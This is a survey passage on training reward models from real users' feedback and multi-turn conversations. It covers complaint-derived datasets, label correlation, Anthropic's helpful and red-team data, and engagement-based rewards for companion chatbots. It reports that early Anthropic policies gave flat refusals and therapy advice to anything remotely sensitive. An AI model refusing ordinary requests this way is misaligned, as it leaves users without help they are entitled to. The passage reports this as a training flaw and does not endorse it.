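A complaint shows that one response was unsatisfactory, but a comparison also needs a better one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want, then write a new response using that summary as an instruction. They also told the model to keep its new responses safe, since some users had asked for harmful content. They labelled the new response as chosen and the one that had drawn the complaint as rejected, which gave them 20,281 examples. The user never saw the chosen response, so the label is GPT-4's guess at what the user would have preferred.

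Training on this data raised the length-adjusted win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. But the same model reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on GPT-4 responses and judgments for prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset with no user feedback. Most of the gain may therefore have come from GPT-4's writing. In the equivalent comparison, Qwen 2, an Alibaba model, did slightly better with UltraFeedback (40.6%) than with the user-feedback data (39.4%). Shi and colleagues also warn that their dataset overrepresents dissatisfied users, who may be a minority.

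Liu and colleagues designed a more direct test of what the feedback adds. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses in three ways: to randomly chosen requests, to requests where the user had complained about the original response, and to those same requests with the complaint included. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set and had GPT-4 score the results. These are the scores for the WildChat data:

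| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| Requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint included | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the benchmark, but did harm on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The pattern was the same with the LMSYS data, except that complaints didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

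They also tried rewarding praised responses and penalising criticised ones, without using the content of the feedback. The results were again mixed. On WildBench, Vicuna's score fell with data from either source, while Mistral's barely changed with the LMSYS data and rose substantially with the WildChat data.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They argue that the feedback helps but AI judges fail to detect its benefit. To test this, they took good answers to 500 difficult requests and made four flawed versions of each, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Two models then revised each of the 2,000 flawed answers, once with simulated user feedback on the error and once without. The researchers repeated the comparison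 with 1,000 examples of real feedback.

| Reviser | Data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real feedback | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and detailed feedback helped most. On a subset of the inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, and 92.8% when told what the problem was. A thumbs-down conveys about as much as the vaguer message, so it lacks much of the information in a typed complaint.

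Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better overall. They looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should always have picked that one. Counting ties as mistakes, it picked that revision 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen with the inserted errors, and 34% and 54% with real feedback. Further analysis suggested that the judge was giving too much weight to style. Similarly, Shi and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 often failed to favour the response that matched a user's wishes unless they gave it those wishes as a checklist.

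The evidence from inserted errors is stronger than the evidence from real feedback, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For real feedback, they used an AI judge to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. The judge agreed poorly with a human check, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. The 34% figure is therefore rather uncertain.

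The reply also doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' training results. The same GPT-4 judge gave models trained with complaints higher scores on MT-Bench and lower scores on WildBench, which a uniform bias against feedback would not produce. A bias that grows with difficulty might produce this pattern, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some sign of one. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix unaided, but only 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the feedback, so we don't know whether better judges would reverse the WildBench result.

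### Feedback that applies to one person

Before they tested the real feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected only the user's own needs. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta may want meat. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and kept only 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the classifications.

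By this count, more than half of the complaints would be misleading if treated as general lessons. Peng and colleagues removed cases of personal preference from one of their test sets, but their training pipeline had no equivalent step. If a few vegans repeatedly objected to cheese in pasta recipes, a pooled reward model, which has no record of who gave each label, could learn that pasta recipes shouldn't contain cheese. Developers can still use such feedback if they can connect it to the person who gave it, as the training method RLHI does.

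### Estimating which users choose carefully

ChatGPT occasionally shows users two responses and asks them to choose. This avoids the problem of interpretation, since the user says directly which response is better. But someone who wants to get on with their work may click on either one without reading both, and OpenAI can't tell from a single click whether the user compared them.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how carefully each user chooses. The product generates the two responses with different models, A and B, where A is generally better. Careful users should then choose A more often than B, while users who click at random will choose each about half the time. In the formula

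$$P(\text{user } j \text{ chooses A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

μ is the share of the time that a fully attentive user would choose A, and η<sub>j</sub> is user *j*'s attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user chooses A 80% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses it 65% of the time, and a random clicker 50%.

Nobody can observe attentiveness directly, so Cai and Li estimate it with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across users. It uses this guess and each user's choices to estimate how attentive that user is likely to be, then updates the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The developer can then drop the least attentive users and train on everyone else's choices.

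We can't determine how attentive a user is from their choices alone. A user who picks A 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1. Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that a company could estimate μ by having experts label a few tens of examples.

The test of the method used 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. A reward model made the careful choices, and the careless ones were random. In one setting, a model trained on all the choices beat the original model 58% of the time. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised this to 64%. This filter made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because careful and careless users then chose response A equally often.

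Real users would be harder to sort. Someone who reads both responses closely but prefers model B's shorter answers would look careless, so the filter would remove minority preferences along with careless choices. The method also needs many choices per person. With μ at 0.74, one of the values in Cai and Li's experiments, a fully attentive user would choose A three times in a row about 41% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random clicker. Three choices are therefore weak evidence of attentiveness, and a developer that kept only the users it was confident about would keep mostly heavy users.

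## How conversation length changes the number and weight of comparisons

A developer that keeps only users who have made many choices will favour heavy users, but heavy users have more influence on training even without that filter. If the developer collects a comparison at every turn, a 40-turn conversation supplies 40 times as many comparisons as a single question, and the usual loss weights each comparison equally.

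Suppose a novelist has 40 labelled turns and 40 other users have one each. As with sampling, her share of the training weight depends on what the developer counts:

| Weighting | Her 40 turns are in one conversation | Her 40 turns are in ten conversations |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 50% | 50% |
| By conversation | 2.4% | 20% |
| By user | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The developer can give each conversation equal weight by dividing the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons from the same conversation. Giving each user equal weight requires dividing by the number of comparisons from the same user instead, which is impossible if an earlier step removed the user IDs without replacing them.

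Weighting by comparison suits a developer who wants the model to do well on the average turn. It's easy to defend if the novelist will also receive half of the model's responses after release. Weighting by user makes more sense for serving the average person. Weighting by conversation is a compromise, but it gives someone who opens a new chat for every question more weight than someone who asks the same questions in one chat.

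### How much information a long conversation carries

None of these shares depends on how much the developer learns from the novelist's choices. If she likes short answers, she will probably pick the shorter response repeatedly, and the developer will learn very little from her fortieth choice about what other people like.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. At 0, labels from the same conversation resemble each other no more than labels from different conversations. At 1, every label in a conversation is the same. If *n* labels come from conversations with *m* labels each, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent labels that would carry as much information, is

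$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is called the design effect, and it comes from the variance of a sum. If each label has variance σ², the sum of *m* independent labels has variance *m*σ². If the labels are correlated, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², for a total of *m*σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). The variance of their average is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times that of an average of *m* independent labels.

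With an illustrative ρ of 0.3, 100 labels from five conversations of 20 turns have a design effect of 6.7, so they carry as much information as about 15 independent labels. If the 100 labels came from 25 conversations of four turns, the effective sample size would be about 53. However long it runs, a single conversation can't carry more information than 1/ρ independent labels, or about 3.3 here. The first 20 turns are equivalent to 3.0 independent labels, and another 20 turns add less than 0.2.

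The same reasoning shows what the choice of weights costs. Suppose the developer uses the 80 comparisons from the novelist and the other 40 users to estimate how often people in general prefer the shorter response. The effective sample size is then:

| Correlation among the novelist's labels | Weighting by comparison | Weighting by user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 42 |
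| 1 | 4 | 41 |

If the novelist's labels are independent, weighting by user wastes almost half of the information. But equal weights lose their advantage once the correlation between her labels reaches about 0.05. At a correlation of 0.3, the developer would get a more precise estimate by discarding all of her labels and keeping the 40 independent ones than by counting every label equally. The most precise estimate would give her about 7% of the weight, much closer to her share of users than to her share of comparisons.

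This calculation applies to one preference at a time, but a reward model learns thousands of preferences at once. The novelist's taste for short answers may be the same at every turn, while her choices between plots may be nearly unrelated from one turn to the next. ρ therefore varies between preferences in the same dataset. Extra turns from the same person can teach a reward model a lot about plots but almost nothing about how long people in general want answers to be.

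A low effective sample size and bias are also separate problems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes them in a model of annotators who work under stress. If stress affects 20% of labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response, the overall preference for that kind of response shifts by 3 percentage points, whether or not the labels are correlated. Correlation only makes the shift harder to measure, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

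### What anyone has measured

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and direct measurements for human preference data are hard to find. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would be equivalent to only about 48 independent annotators. But they chose 0.1 for illustration too, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Their groups consist of different people who share an employer and working conditions, and the correlation between one person's choices in the same conversation could well be higher.

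*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation among repeated ratings by AI judges, with language models rating each item ten times. On the VerifyBench benchmark, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly therefore adds little information. The correlation among a person's comparisons within a conversation is probably lower, because each turn presents two new responses.

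Votes on the same prompt might also be correlated, so Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, checked for repeated prompts in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two models. For any given pair of models, more than 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once, and removing the few repeats changed the results by less than 0.1 percentage points. Because the check grouped votes only by prompt, votes from the same person or the same long conversation could still be correlated.

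Lee's paper shows why the effective sample size matters in practice. A developer needs about 731 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one model to another 56% of the time. If the judgments came from 20-turn conversations with a ρ of 0.3, the developer would need about 4,900. Lee describes the paper's limits as best cases because any dependence between judgments makes detection harder.

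Another check is to leave out one person at a time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had each annotator compare the same 60 pairs of short stories. One annotator worked much faster than the rest, with a median of 108 seconds per pair, and might have been careless. Removing that person's judgments changed the overall win rate by 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the quality being judged, which was within the range for removing other annotators. This suggests that one person has limited influence when everyone judges the same number of pairs, but in most preference data some people judge more pairs than others.

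A developer with conversation IDs could estimate ρ from its existing data. Suppose users pick the shorter response half the time overall, and each conversation has 20 labels. If the labels were independent, the share of shorter choices would vary between conversations with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation were 29 points, the variance would be 6.7 times as large, which implies a ρ of 0.3. The developer could repeat this for other traits, such as a preference for lists or clarifying questions, and group the labels by user as well as by conversation.

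### How InstructGPT grouped its rankings

OpenAI ran into correlated labels when it trained InstructGPT, although the correlation came from rankings, not long conversations. To collect data faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of *K* responses produces *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking gave six to 36.

Those 36 comparisons contain much less information than 36 separate judgments. Once an annotator has ranked nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. If the annotator misread the prompt, the mistake can also affect all 36.

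Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning details of the training examples that did not help it predict new choices. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the reward model was updated on the same text up to eight times in one pass.

Their solution was to keep all the comparisons from one ranking together in a single batch element, the unit that training processes as one example, and to divide the loss by the number of comparisons:

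$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The reward model no longer overfitted, and it predicted held-out choices much better. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each response only once and reused its score in every comparison.

The division also gave every prompt the same weight. In the shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine ranked responses had six times the weight of a prompt with four. A customer with many prompts could still have more weight than a customer with one, up to OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per user.

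A developer could treat a conversation in the same way, by keeping its turns together and dividing the loss by the number of turns. The tenant's three comparisons would then each count for a third. Lambert notes that developers commonly make each turn of a conversation a separate training prompt, and warns that they need to do this carefully to avoid biasing the data. They usually exclude the earlier turns from the loss, so the tenant's first letter serves only as context when the model trains on her third question.

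Overfitting is probably a smaller problem with conversations than with rankings. The tenant's first message appears in all three of her training examples, but the reward model scores two new responses in each one. In a ranking, it scores the same responses repeatedly. Grouping the turns might therefore improve accuracy less than it did for InstructGPT, while having just as large an effect on how much each person's choices count.

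### Anthropic's helpful and red-team conversations

Anthropic's 2022 dataset illustrates how a long conversation affects the content of comparisons as well as their number. Bai and colleagues asked annotators to hold two kinds of conversation. In one, annotators asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful response at each turn. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to make the model behave badly and chose the more harmful response.

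Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so helpful and red-team conversations diverge as they get longer. By the fourth turn, the context contains three responses that were each chosen over an alternative, for being more helpful in a helpful conversation or more harmful in a red-team one. If an annotator has already coaxed the model into planning half of a bank robbery, both candidates for the next turn may well continue the plan.

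Training treats the response that a red-teamer picked as the worse one. The reward model can therefore learn which of two bad replies is worse, but it sees few good ones. Bai and colleagues say that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like. They wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Their late-turn comparisons contained almost no examples of this.

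Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. This was partly due to the direction of the conversations, but also because a flat refusal is enough to score well on most red-team prompts and is easier to learn than being helpful. They partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others have annotators choose the better response in both helpfulness and red-team conversations.

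The helpful conversations have a milder version of the same problem. A user of the released model normally gets one response per turn and has to continue from it, however bad it is. In the training data, the annotator has already removed the worse response at every earlier turn. The reward model is therefore trained on fewer conversations in which the assistant needs to recover from a mistake, and this gap probably widens as conversations get longer.

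Bai and colleagues collected the data in three stages, with better models at each stage:

| Stage | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An initial assistant model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model selecting from usually 16 candidates | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | None |

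Conversations had about four comparisons each, so the 162,000 comparisons come from roughly 40,000 conversations. Choices were harder to predict in the online stage, where both responses tended to be good. The final reward model correctly predicted 67% of the held-out choices from that stage, compared with 74% from the base stage.

The reward model predicted annotators' choices somewhat more accurately on the first turn than on later ones, where its accuracy was nearly constant. This suggests that annotators didn't become careless as conversations went on, because random choices would have been harder to predict. But it doesn't show that later turns added much information, since a reward model that has learned an annotator's tastes from nine choices can predict the tenth well.

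### The 20 people behind most of Anthropic's data

The comparisons were also grouped by worker. Anthropic first invited workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and about 20 of them supplied roughly 80% of the data. Because the loss gave every comparison equal weight, those 20 people also had about 80% of the influence on the reward model.

When each annotator supplies many labels, even a tiny correlation between them matters. Suppose 20 annotators supply 5,000 comparisons each, and the correlation between any two labels from the same annotator is only 0.01. As evidence about what people in general prefer, the 100,000 comparisons are worth about 1,960 independent ones. Another 100,000 from the same 20 people would raise this to only about 1,980, while another 100,000 from 20 new people would double it.

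Anthropic reviewed these prolific workers and kept the ones whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, rather than selecting them by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check. They later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons. They had also discouraged repetition, and they suspected that people who had done the task many times moved on to more esoteric conversations. If so, the workers whose choices carried the most weight also made the requests least like an ordinary user's.

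How Anthropic paid workers also affected whose choices counted. It eventually relied on about 30 regular workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Upwork workers, whom Anthropic could easily pay by the hour, supplied 15–20% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. The Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid per task, supplied the other 80–85%. Bai and colleagues say the Mechanical Turk workers tended to opt in to more work and had an incentive to finish conversations quickly. Weighting each worker equally would have given the two groups about equal influence.

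NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* spread the work much more widely, using more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for 40,476 examples. Each example had three to five judgments, so each person made roughly 20 to 30 on average, plus those on examples that NVIDIA discarded. Some annotators could have made many more than the average, but 20 people could not easily have dominated the data.

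NVIDIA also stopped repeated judgments from adding weight. It averaged the three judgments of each pair that agreed most closely into one label, so a pair judged by five people counted no more than a pair judged by three.

### How many turns preference datasets contain

Public preference datasets mostly contain short conversations. Length is measured in turns for some datasets and in comparisons extracted per conversation for others. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images, reports the share of conversations above a certain length. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) describes a way to extract several comparisons from each conversation without human labels, and applies it to the EduFeedback dataset.

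| Dataset | Year | Length | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and red-team data | 2022 | About 4 comparisons per conversation | Every turn |
| Llama 3, general English | 2024 | 4.1 turns | Every turn |
| Llama 3, coding | 2024 | 3.2 turns | Every turn |
| Llama 3, multilingual | 2024 | 1.8 turns | Every turn |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 2.8 turns of context | Last response |
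| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 3.5 turns of context | Last response |
| InterMT | 2025 | 42% have five or more turns | Every turn and the whole conversation |
| EduFeedback pairs | 2026 | About 2.5 comparisons per conversation | No human judgment |

Context length varies widely in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the standard deviation of 4.1 turns exceeds the mean of 3.5. Since no context can have fewer than one turn, many must be very short and a few very long. If NVIDIA had labelled every turn, those few long conversations would have supplied a large share of the comparisons.

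Turn counts also understate the growth in length. Between HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, the average number of context turns rose by a quarter, from 2.8 to 3.5, but the average context became almost four times as long, from 711 to 2,638 characters. Coding contexts were the longest, averaging 3,343 characters.

These figures reflect how developers built the datasets more than how people use chatbots. Multilingual conversations have fewer turns than general English or coding ones in the Llama 3 data, but the most of any category in HelpSteer3-Preference, at 4.0 turns. NVIDIA took the multilingual and coding prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users, who may be more likely to share a long exchange than a quick question.

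InterMT's conversations are also grouped by starting question, because it expanded each question into at least eight conversations before filtering. Conversations that begin with the same question are likely to resemble each other, so weighting by conversation would still overstate how much independent information the dataset contains.

The EduFeedback method shows how easily the number of comparisons can grow without new judgments. A conventional method would have taken one comparison from each of the 26,621 conversations, but EduFeedback creates one for each of the assistant's responses, 65,606 in total. It does this by assuming that the first response is the best answer to the user's prompt because it is the most direct. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* reports a human evaluation that supports this assumption for short, factual conversations,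 but warns against using it as a general method. The assumption would fail for the tenant, who asked for a second letter because the first was too mild. If it is wrong for a conversation, it may be wrong for every comparison taken from that conversation.

### Cutting off the start of a conversation

A reward model can process only a limited amount of text. Bai and colleagues limited their earlier reward models to 1,024 tokens and a later one to 2,048. In the Llama 3 data, four average English responses total 1,084 tokens, so a four-turn conversation with such responses would exceed the smaller limit even without the user's messages.

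If the developer cuts off the start of the conversation, the reason for a label may be lost even though the label stays the same. Suppose the tenant says in her first message that she has already phoned her landlord three times, and at the third turn she rejects a response that tells her to phone him. A reward model trained without her first message may learn that telling tenants to phone their landlords is bad advice, even for those who haven't tried it. This problem occurs mostly in long conversations.

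Developers can avoid this by leaving out very long conversations. NVIDIA limited contexts to 2,000 words, and WildReward dropped requests with more than 20 turns of history. Such limits stop a few very long conversations from dominating the data, but they also remove the turns in which a model is most likely to stop following an earlier instruction. They change the mix of users too, probably by excluding more programmers than people with quick questions.

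### Labelling only the last turn

According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only for the final prompt of a conversation. Each conversation then supplies one comparison, so weighting by comparison is the same as weighting by conversation. A 40-turn conversation has no more weight than a single question, although the annotator has to read far more text to label it. The novelist's share would fall from 50% to 2.4% if all her turns were in one conversation, but only to 20% if they were split across ten.

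The drawback is that last turns are unrepresentative. A first response would be compared only if the conversation ended there, so the tenant's opening request, which led to two more turns, would never get its own label. Complaints are also more common in later turns. Choosing one turn at random from each conversation would keep the weights equal and also cover the opening turns of long conversations.

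*MUSIC* (2025) cuts existing conversations at random turns for a related reason. It argues that two conversations differing only in their last response give a reward model little information about behaviour that takes several turns to appear, such as contradicting an earlier answer. After each cut, the method builds new, contrasting continuations that last several turns.

It is less clear whether longer contexts improve the trained model. *AIR* (2025) compared preference data built from single-turn and multi-turn contexts. The multi-turn data raised scores on the second turn of MT-Bench by 0.7 points, which *AIR* calls marginal, and did not help on single-turn benchmarks. Two turns are too few to test whether a model remembers what the user said ten turns earlier, and *AIR* acknowledges that current benchmarks put little emphasis on long conversations. Still, the result is a reason to doubt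 that developers should give a conversation more weight simply because it has more turns.

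## Rewards taken from what happens later in the conversation

Most of the labels described so far are assigned as soon as a response appears or inferred from the user's next message, but some effects of a response take longer to show. Suppose the tenant asks for a letter about her broken heating and gives no details. The model could write a general letter at once. She would then ask it, in separate messages, to mention that she has phoned three times, that her landlord is a housing association, that there is a baby in the flat and that she wants a deadline. At the sixth turn she would ask what to do if the landlord ignores the letter. Alternatively, the model could start by asking for those four details, write a complete letter at the second turn and answer her final question at the third.

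An annotator who compares the two first responses, a finished letter and a question, will probably choose the letter. The Bradley–Terry loss will then lower the question's score, even though the question would have saved three turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) argues that annotators can hardly avoid this mistake, because they can't tell whether asking was better until they see the user's reply and what the model does with it.

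The annotator could compare the two finished conversations instead, and would probably prefer the shorter one. But that judgment doesn't show which response deserves the credit, which is called the credit assignment problem. If the last answer in the short conversation gets housing law wrong, rewarding the whole conversation makes both the useful question and the error more likely.

With enough data, the error should stop being rewarded on average, because it will also appear in conversations that annotators reject, but this could take many conversations. If six responses contribute equally and independently to a judgment, five-sixths of the variation in judgments comes from responses other than the one the developer wants to assess.

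### Chai's reward for continuing

In 2023, Chai Research tried using the length of the conversation itself as the judgment. Its app lets people talk to chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a response as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. In a conversation of *N* turns, *N* − *i* user messages follow response *i*, so the label is

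$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They tried values of *K* from 1 to 8, and 2 worked best. In the tenant's six-turn conversation, this rule would give each of the four incomplete letters a 1. The complete letter would get a 0 because she sent only one more message after it.

Long conversations also supply most of the positive labels. A novelist's 40-turn conversation would produce 38 positive labels and two negative ones, while 40 people who each ask one question and leave would produce 40 negative ones. A reward model could learn that novelists get better replies than other people do. Comparing only responses to the same message would cancel out some of that bias, but a learned preference for storytelling could still affect the replies to someone who wanted a fact.

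Irvine and colleagues trained a classifier, based on OpenAI's small GPT-2 model, to predict the label from the recent conversation and the new response. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model fine-tuned on novels, wrote four responses to each message, and the app sent the one the classifier scored highest. This method, called best-of-*N* selection, changes what users see without changing the chatbot's weights. Choosing from 16 responses instead of four made conversations about 14% longer but took four times as much computation.

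In live tests, the researchers randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model. One reward model, trained on 12 million responses, raised the average conversation length by 51%. A separate 30-day test also tried a different label, based on whether the user pressed a button to get a new response:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
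|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact size of the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is uncertain, but the combined label clearly raised retention more than continuation alone.

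The length measure also excluded the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. With so many extreme values, the average doesn't settle as more conversations come in, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This measure would not have changed if the reward model had turned 400-message conversations into 4,000-message ones. The paper is also unfinished in places. For example, it gives the gain from setting *K* to 2 as "X%".

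### Companion chatbots since Chai

Companies that make companion chatbots have published little about how they train them. An exception is Meta, which lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Like Chai, Meta trained a model to predict whether the user would continue, here within ten minutes, but relied on it much less. Meta found behavioural signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so its main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two responses. It used predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up only to select training examples.

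Nie and colleagues also controlled which conversations entered the data. At least 10% of the samples were first turns, no character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, and they balanced short and long exchanges. During training, the policy received a fixed conversation history and wrote one response, as in ordinary RLHF, so it wasn't trained directly on later consequences.

Meta tested each of eight versions on the public for a week, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of use by 2.9%. The reward model scored it higher than the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations used to build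 the reward model. A week is too short to show whether the people who talked more were later glad they had.

### Comparing finished conversations

Shani and colleagues found a way to judge whole conversations and still give each response its own credit. Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest rival π′:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

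Here *P* is the probability that a judge prefers a finished conversation from π to one from π′ with the same starting prompt. To assign credit within a conversation, the method estimates how each response changes the chance of winning:

$$Q(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{h'=h}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[x_{h'}] \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h\Big]$$

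Here, *x<sub>h</sub>* is the conversation up to turn *h*, *y<sub>h</sub>* is the response at that turn and *x<sub>H+1</sub>* is the finished conversation. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and α sets its strength. During training, the rival policy is the current policy.

Suppose the tenant's conversation has a 50% chance of winning before the model replies and a 65% chance after the model asks for the details. Ignoring the penalty, the question gets a credit of 0.15, although nobody judged it separately. If the legal error at the third turn then lowers the chance from 70% to 60%, that response gets −0.10, even if the final result is still a win. A second model, trained on many finished conversations, estimates these chances.

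Shani and colleagues tested the method on simulated lessons, in which one language model played a teacher and another a student with particular learning habits. They compared it with single-turn RLHF, where an AI judge had to guess how each response would affect the rest of the lesson, and with a version of RLHF that scored whole lessons. Google's Gemini Ultra then picked the better lesson. A variant called MTPO-τ did best:

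| Comparison | Win rate, 770-million-parameter models | Win rate, 3-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-lesson RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against whole-lesson RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The researchers also tried a stronger single-turn method, which played out the rest of the lesson before judging each candidate response. MTPO-τ still won 63% of the time, according to a smaller AI judge. The researchers suggest that the single-turn method's estimates become outdated as the policy changes, because the rest of the lesson would then go differently.

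The teacher, student and judge were all language models, and Gemini Ultra had also supplied the preferences used in training. The high win rates therefore show that the policy learned to give lessons Gemini Ultra rates highly, but not that anyone learned more from them. The method does seem to learn a lot from simple comparisons, though. In a separate test with a simulated car dealer, a policy trained only on comparisons between sales got about the same price as one trained on the prices themselves.

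### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A developer who wants to score the tenant's first response can't ask her to live through both versions of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use a language model to play the user instead. They give it a hidden goal, let it continue the conversation after each candidate response, and score what follows. The reward for response *m<sub>j</sub>* is

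$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\big]$$

where *t<sub>1:j</sub>* is the conversation so far, including the response, *t<sup>f</sup>* is the simulated future and *g* is the user's goal. The score *R*\* for the whole conversation has three parts:

$$R^* \simeq R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

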